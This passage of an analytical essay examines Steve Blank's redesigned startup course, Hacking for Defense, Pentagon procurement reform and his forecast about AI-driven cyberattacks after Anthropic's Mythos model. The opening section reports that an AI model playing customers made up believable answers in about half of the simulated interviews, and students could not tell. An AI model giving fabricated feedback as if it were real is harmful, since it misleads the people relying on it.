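### Simulated customers

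The instructors also had students interview an AI model playing a customer and compare its answers with those of real people. Ethier (2026), who talked to Blank, reports in *The Man Who Disrupted Entrepreneurship Education Says AI Just Disrupted Him* that half of the simulated interviews "were hallucinating". In those interviews, the model gave believable feedback with no basis in reality, and students could not tell until they compared it with the real answers.

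According to Blank, the students created the simulated customers with the tools Listen Labs and Viewpoints AI. Neither he nor Ethier says how many interviews the comparison covered, who decided which interviews were hallucinated, or by what rule. It is also unclear whether one invented answer was enough for a whole interview to count as hallucinated.

I would most like to see a comparison between real customers, which is missing. Two restaurant owners may disagree completely about refrigerators without either of them making anything up. If two sets of real interviews also differed half the time, a mismatch with the simulated ones would mean little. The "half" figure is a good reason to check simulated interviews against real ones, but it is not an estimate of how often the simulated ones are wrong.

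### The redesigned course

Blank spent the summer of 2026 reworking the class with his fellow instructors. He told Ethier that nobody was better placed to shoot Lean in the head than the person who came up with it. He published the results on his blog in four posts between September 23 and 30: *The Year AI Came For Us*, *AI Killed the MVP*, *The World Outside the Classroom Changed, The Class Didn't* and *Lean LaunchPad – The Next Generation*.

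The new class replaces the term "minimum viable product" with "initial untested product" to remind everyone that no customer has confirmed any part of what a team brings on the first day. Before that day, the team must also have recorded at least ten interviews, half of them in person, with real people other than Stanford students.

For the first four weeks, teams may show customers only a "snippet", a small part of the product that tests one guess. If the founders with the refrigerator sensor took the class, they might arrive with a complete monitoring system, but they would show a clinic's nurse only an automatically filled temperature log, to learn whether keeping the record by hand bothers her. They would test prices, sales channels and costs separately. The course still includes simulated interviews, but students must check and correct them against live ones.

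In week four, the team must either show evidence that customers care, will pay and will choose its product over rivals, or change direction. Blank wants this deadline to make teams slow down and think, as building a prototype used to do.

From week five the team looks for a design partner, a customer that contributes staff time, data or access to its systems in return for early use of the product or influence over it. This brings selling into a class that used to discourage it. Blank expects some students to exaggerate their partnerships and others to settle for the first willing partner when a bigger opportunity lies elsewhere.

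Blank replaces product/market fit with a different goal for each kind of product. For business software the goal is "agent outcome fit", which applies when an AI agent does the work instead of a person using the software. If the refrigerator founders sold an agent that kept the temperature record, they would meet Blank's four conditions for this fit once the clinic had defined acceptable work, the agent met that standard in daily use, the clinic let it file the record, and the nurse stopped writing temperatures down.

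These conditions are more concrete than product/market fit, but they leave out price and the number of customers. An agent could meet all four at a single clinic that is unlike other clinics. The course addresses this gap in its week-four review, which covers market size and willingness to pay.

### Whether the method needed replacing

Other teachers of startup methods have drawn milder conclusions about the same AI tools, though not in reply to Blank. The consultancy Kromatic, which reissued its 2015 handbook with the same 51 experiments, argues in *What AI Changed About Finding Product/Market Fit (and What It Didn't)* (2026) that AI made prototypes faster to build but did not change which experiment to run or what counts as evidence. In MIT Sloan's *4 ways to navigate entrepreneurship in the age of AI*, Bill Aulet and Jenny Larios Berlin of MIT add AI to their existing method, Disciplined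 Entrepreneurship. All of them have an interest in protecting their existing material, as Blank did until this year.

One reader of Blank's April post, who works with very small businesses, commented that entrepreneurs have always built instead of listening. Blank's definition supports this view, since a full product built before anyone has stated a guess is not a minimum viable product. On this reading, AI left the method intact, but instructors can no longer take a working prototype as a sign that students have done the interviews.

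Blank partly agrees, since he says the class's foundational beliefs are unchanged and keeps the interviews, the canvas and the pivots. But he also argues that easier product development changes what a startup has to discover. The older class let teams largely ignore competitors, but if customers and rivals can copy a product in days, founders must also find out early what would prevent copying, such as data nobody else has.

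Blank calls the new syllabus a hypothesis and plans to test it at Stanford in spring 2027. The published draft still has "TBD" for weeks six to eight, when teams are supposed to win over their design partners.

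## Defense innovation, China and AI, 2016 to 2026

Blank came back to defense through the history of Silicon Valley. His time at ESL, the intelligence contractor, had left him curious about where such companies came from. By 2009 he was giving a lecture called "The Secret History of Silicon Valley", in which he argues that military and intelligence money helped create the region. He once gave it as the keynote at the annual conference of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm. In *If I Told You I'd Have to Kill You* (2009), he recalls that about 100 of the 300 guests wore badges with only a first name and last initial.

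The lecture's main character is Fred Terman, Stanford's dean of engineering after the Second World War. Terman used 1946 grants from the Office of Naval Research to set up an electronics laboratory at Stanford, and staffed it with people who had built electronic warfare equipment under him during the war. In *The Secret History of Silicon Valley Part V*, Blank credits Stanford, the military and the intelligence agencies with starting the entrepreneurial culture that people in Silicon Valley now take for granted.

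The Navy's research office gives much the same account in *Unraveling 'Knotty' Problems* (2021), though it has an obvious interest in the story. Hackford notes in *Get Out of the Building* (2020) that some historians argue nearly the opposite, that conflict with the government explains the Valley's early success. The grants and the laboratory are well documented, so it is safe to say that military money helped. It is harder to show that the money was decisive, because MIT received far more of it during the war, yet Silicon Valley developed in California.

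### Hacking for Defense

In 2016 Blank started a class called Hacking for Defense with two retired Army colonels, Pete Newell and Joe Felter. Newell had run the Rapid Equipping Force, an Army office that got new equipment to soldiers quickly, and now heads the consultancy BMNT. Felter had served in the Special Forces and was working at Stanford. They thought students at research universities had little contact with the problems their government was trying to solve. So they adapted the Lean LaunchPad, in which teams test an idea through weekly interviews, and asked military and intelligence agencies to supply the problems. Congress made the class a federal program through the following year's defense legislation.

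One early team worked for Navy SEAL trainers, who tracked their candidates' progress inefficiently. The students interviewed more than 100 people and built a web app that made the tracking quicker, according to The Stanford Daily's *'Hacking for Defense' class puts Stanford's relationship with military center stage* (2017).

An agency does not sell anything, so Blank's version of the Business Model Canvas, the Mission Model Canvas, replaces revenue with "mission achievement." The team has to define success for the agency, such as fewer casualties or a faster repair. "Beneficiaries" replace customers, and the box for sales channels becomes one for deployment, meaning how the product reaches its users.

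The people in the military who would use a product usually can't buy it. In the invented example of the refrigerator sensor, the nurse who wanted it worked in the same clinic as the person who paid for it. A soldier who wants a drone detector depends on one office to write the requirement and another to run the purchase, and a company may already hold the contract for the equipment the detector would replace. Congress also sets aside money for particular purposes, so an office may be able to fund research on a detector but not buy one. A team can therefore have enthusiastic users but no way to sell its product. Blank's equivalent of product/market fit is "mission/solution fit", but students must also find out who could sign a contract and with what money.

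In 2026, a student team called SwarmShield began with the cost of shooting down cheap drones with expensive missiles. In *Solving Yesterday's Problems Will Kill You* (2026), Blank puts a Stinger missile at $400,000 and an Iranian Shahed-type attack drone at about $20,000. The assigned problem could have led to cheaper missiles, lasers or jammers, but by the end of the class the team had settled on one missing part, guidance for the last stretch of flight that would let a cheap, throwaway drone find and hit an attacking drone at night. Their prototype used off-the-shelf image recognition software to detect and track drones.

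The revised problem is much easier to test, because it only requires checking whether the prototype finds a drone in the dark. But it doesn't settle the original question of cost. If an interceptor cost $10,000 and hit once in 40 attempts, bringing down each drone would cost $400,000, as much as a Stinger.

Blank reports in *Hacking for Defense @ Stanford 2026* (2026) that 70 universities now teach the class, more than 20 of them in Britain. At Stanford, 42 students interviewed 1,132 people, about 27 per student. He mentions nine teams at one point and eight at another, and describes eight.

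There seems to be no independent evaluation of whether the class works. Blank reports the number of universities, students and interviews, not the number of products that an agency went on to use. He told *Wired* about a survey in which students said they had come for interesting problems and left wanting to help national defense, but he was their teacher and they had chosen a defense class. Some teams have become companies, including Vannevar Labs, which makes software for the military. A useful study would follow every problem the agencies submitted and determine, some years later, whether the sponsor was using anything it would not otherwise have had.

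### From public service to defense companies

In the early days of the class, Newell said its point was not to create companies or make money. Blank now calls it a "national security incubator" and says most teams form defense companies. He attributes the change to the Pentagon beginning to buy from startups and to the amount of venture capital available to them.

The change strengthens an objection that Dan Walls, a doctoral student and member of Students for Alternatives to Militarism, made to The Stanford Daily in 2017. Walls said that the class embedded military functions in a civilian institution, and that a student whose startup sells to the military has a financial reason to support going to war. A Stanford spokesperson replied, without addressing the financial motive, that the university does no classified research, the class uses only unclassified information, and the military has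 no say in university policy.

Blank defends the class by pointing to the end of the draft, which he thinks let presidents and Congress fight "perpetual wars" without involving the public. He wants more civilians to have a stake in such decisions. Walls objected that a defense startup gives people a reason to want a war, whereas a draft gives them a reason to avoid one. Blank could reply that a company can also profit from deterring wars, but he has no evidence that the class makes students more skeptical of military action. If anything, his survey suggests that students come to identify more closely with the military.

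Several of the 2026 instructors were also investors, including the head of Lockheed Martin's venture capital arm, a partner at America's Frontier Fund and a venture partner at Shield Capital, which invests in defense startups. Lockheed Martin and Boeing were among the sponsors. The investors know how the Pentagon buys, which the students need to learn, but they also gain if the students decide that a new company is the answer to a military problem.

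Student opinion has moved closer to Blank's views since 2017. A former Stanford student told the radio program Marketplace that defense companies used to draw protests at ordinary career fairs, but that 300 students came to a new fair just for defense companies.

### The Gordian Knot Center and two advisory boards

In November 2021 Blank, Felter and Raj Shah, an investor who had earlier run the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, opened the Gordian Knot Center for National Security Innovation at Stanford. The Office of Naval Research was its first sponsor. In *penitus cogitare, cito agere*, Blank (2021) presents this sponsorship as a repeat of the Navy office's support for Terman 75 years earlier. Neither side's announcement gives the size of the grant.

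The center took over Hacking for Defense and a class on technology and great power competition that was required for Stanford's international policy students. It also trains officials and gives policy advice. When Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks visited about six months after the opening, 25 students, scholars and alumni presented its work. At the time, the center had 25 "defense innovation scholars" and planned to double that number by the end of the year.

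Blank has also advised the Pentagon directly, but only for short periods. In 2020 he joined the Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders who advise the secretary of defense. That December, Acting Secretary Christopher Miller dismissed about half the members and appointed replacements, including the former Trump campaign officials Corey Lewandowski and David Bossie. Miller kept Blank, but Blank resigned three days later. In his resignation letter, Blank (2020) called his work "a service to the country not to a party" and said he could not have told which party any of his colleagues belonged to.

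His second post was on the Navy's new Science and Technology Board, whose members the Navy announced in *SECNAV Establishes DON Science and Technology Board* (2023). In April 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ended the service of all members of the department's advisory committees in a memo, *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025). The memo allowed individual exceptions, but nothing suggests that Blank received one. He still spoke of his seats on both boards as current in a 2026 interview with The Stanford Review, but he was probably speaking loosely, since his own biography lists no reappointment to either.

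### Why the Pentagon buys slowly

Blank traces the trouble to 1962, when Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, imposed a formal system of planning and budgeting. *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed* (2025) describes the system that followed as a chain of separate offices in which nobody was responsible for the result. Writing the requirement took a year or more, laboratory work three to six years, and a contractor's prototypes another three or four. Production took one or two years for something simple and five to ten for an aircraft or ship.

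He puts the total at 8 to 16 years, but his stages add up to roughly 8 to 13 years for simple products and 12 to 21 for complex ones. After Hicks's visit, he gave 9 to 26 years for major programs. All of these are far too long for a drone whose design changes every few weeks, so the exact figure hardly matters to his argument. It matters more for a submarine, where much of the time goes into engineering that no purchasing reform will remove.

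Blank's urgency comes from China, which he thinks has adopted methods Silicon Valley invented and delivers weapons in a fraction of the time, though he gives no Chinese delivery times. He points to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of making commercial technology available to the armed forces, and says that companies there must have a Communist Party representative. The formal rule requires a party organization only where at least three party members work. He also worries about Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and says the West's economy would collapse if it lost them.

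Blank's proposed remedy in *Here's What Happened When Deputy Secretary of Defense Dr. Kathleen Hicks visited* was to create new national champions in fields such as AI, drones and space. He wanted the Defense Department to pick winners and give them contracts of more than $100 million, large enough to interest the best venture-funded companies. He also wanted Congress to offer investors large tax breaks, and he called for new weapons within 18 months.

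Blank does not think startups can replace government science. He told The Stanford Review that the administration's cuts to university research were like China's decision in the 1400s to burn its treasure fleet, because the cuts would destroy a lead that America might not regain.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Hegseth announced an overhaul that Blank welcomed as "big, bold and brave and long overdue". By then the administration was calling the department the Department of War. The main change put one official, a portfolio acquisition executive, in charge of each group of related weapons, from requirements to maintenance. These officials can accept a product that is good enough now instead of waiting for one that meets every requirement. They are expected to buy commercial products first and keep two suppliers through initial production.

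Blank described this as lean methodology and expected the big contractors to spend heavily on lobbying against it. The same secretary had cleared out the advisory boards seven months earlier, so Blank's praise was not partisan. It suits his interests, though, because in the same post he offered to help the department's training university.

He had also compiled a phone book of military buyers, the *PEO Directory* (2025), because his students kept asking whom to call. He warned in it that people change jobs so often that it was out of date the day he wrote it. He updated it for the new organization that December. By spring 2026 it held about 5,700 names and a guide to selling to the department.

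Blank was enthusiastic, but he had one reservation from the start, which was that the services still planned to settle requirements up front. In March 2026 he warned that many of the weapons they were about to buy would be "for yesterday's problems". He compared the situation to the roadside bombs of Iraq and Afghanistan. Each time American forces fielded a jammer, their enemies changed the trigger within weeks. The United States spent more than $75 billion on countering the bombs. Drone makers can now change radio links or software just as quickly, so buying an outdated jammer faster doesn't help much.

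Blank proposes sending small teams to live with combat units and look for problems rather than products. A central group would check that each problem is real and aim to field a 70 percent solution within weeks. It would then measure whether the solution worked, whether soldiers used it and how the enemy adapted, and share the findings with every other unit. The proposal applies customer development to war, where the enemy deliberately changes what soldiers need. It suits jammers and software well, but Blank does not explain how it would apply to ships or nuclear weapons, where a 70 percent solution may be useless or dangerous.

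The strongest criticism of the reforms also bears on the measuring step in Blank's plan. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and damaging to oversight. If fewer independent testers check whether weapons work, the officials who bought them quickly will largely judge their own purchases.

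In a 2024 paper for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, Michael Brenes and William Hartung warned that venture capital and private equity firms seeking fast returns would push the Pentagon toward unproven weapons. Blank agrees that investors hold power there. He told The Stanford Review that private equity had in effect acquired the defense purchasing establishment, since Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg and other leaders come from that business. He called the contest with China "a battle between Private Equity and the Communist Party". He thinks private equity's influence helps the Pentagon move faster, and he says little about conflicts of interest.

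Blank's own history of the old system supports the critics more than he acknowledges. McNamara acted because the services had rushed to buy new technology, duplicated each other's weapons and failed to budget for maintaining them. Officials judged on delivery dates will face some of the same temptations.

### Going underground

In April 2026 Blank turned from weapons procurement to protecting what a country already has. In *Nowhere Is Safe*, Blank (2026) argues that cheap drones threaten everything valuable on the surface, including refineries, data centers and parked aircraft. The Air Force had planned to scatter its planes among remote bases instead of building hardened shelters. During that year's war with Iran, it lost a radar plane and refueling tankers parked in the open.

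Ukraine has put up about 500 miles of netting over its roads so far, but netting gives little protection against anything heavier than a small drone. Concrete bunkers take years to build. Blank wants something between the two, such as tunnels 15 to 30 feet down that crews could dig quickly or assemble from ready-made sections. He cites Gaza as evidence that tunnels can survive a war, saying Israel had destroyed only about 40 percent of the tunnels there after two and a half years of fighting.

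Blank's case for tunnels is good for ammunition, fuel and command posts but weaker for the aircraft he begins with. He imagines a tunnel 12 feet wide, but a KC-135 tanker has a wingspan of about 130 feet. Large planes would need hardened shelters of the kind the Air Force chose not to build. Blank gives no costs, and the speeds he mentions, such as boring a hundred meters or so a week, are goals for machines that someone would have to develop.

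A prominent supporter of the argument, a former chief of naval research, extended it to war plans in DefenseScoop's *The future of war arrived. We aren't ready*. Judging by the career he describes, the writer is Lorin Selby, who led the Navy's research office when it sponsored Blank's center. He now works with companies that build autonomous weapons, so his agreement is not independent.

### AI and the arithmetic of Mythos

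Blank first warned prominently about AI in April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, placing it among the inventions that have transformed human life and "might ultimately kill us all". He has since come to doubt that governments can do much. When Britain's Foreign Office invited him to discuss regulation, he told officials that it was too late to contain AI. He told The Stanford Review that he was watching for AI that writes its own next generation, after which he saw no limit to its growth. He also said he feared its use in domestic surveillance and disinformation.

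His most specific forecast concerns Mythos, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave selected companies early access in spring 2026 so they could repair their systems. In *Anthropic Mythos*, Blank predicts that unskilled attackers will have similar tools within a year. He argues that large companies will patch their software, but water utilities, hospitals and school districts will not keep up. He expects spy agencies to lose their secret ways into foreign systems as others find and close them. He also says, without offering evidence, that governments deliberately created some of the flaws.

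If attackers' capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year (three doublings) and 64-fold in two years (six doublings). Blank concludes from this that a response adequate now would be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two.

The multiplication is right, but Blank gives no source for the four-month doubling time. He may have been thinking of estimates by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that the length of software tasks leading models can complete has doubled about every four months since 2024. Task length doesn't measure how much damage an attacker can do. The result also depends heavily on the rate, since doubling every eight months would give a factor of 2.8 after one year and 8 after two.

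Blank's figures also assume that defenders do not improve, though he hopes that AI will eventually help them catch up. If defenders' capability doubled every six months, they would improve 16-fold in two years while attackers improved 64-fold, so the gap would grow by a factor of four rather than 64. If defenders improved as fast as attackers, the gap would not grow at all. Blank's own first recommendation is to measure the gap through exercises in which one team attacks and another defends.

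A reader commented under the article that Anthropic was hyping an incremental improvement so it could charge large companies premium prices, and linked to an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport on whether Mythos is terrifying or just hype. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in sounding impressive. But Blank's forecast depends on the rate of improvement rather than one model, and a series of modest improvements could still add up to the growth he describes.

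Blank's forecast implies that attackers' capability quadrupled between April and December 2026. There seems to be no published measurement that could confirm this. The deadline for his prediction about unskilled attackers is spring 2027.

Blank also recommends measuring how long each organization takes to put a fix into use after finding a problem, which would show whether hospitals and water utilities are falling behind as he expects. He wants buyers of new security products to specify how fast the products must close the gap, rather than list features. Installing updates quickly also has risks. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide.
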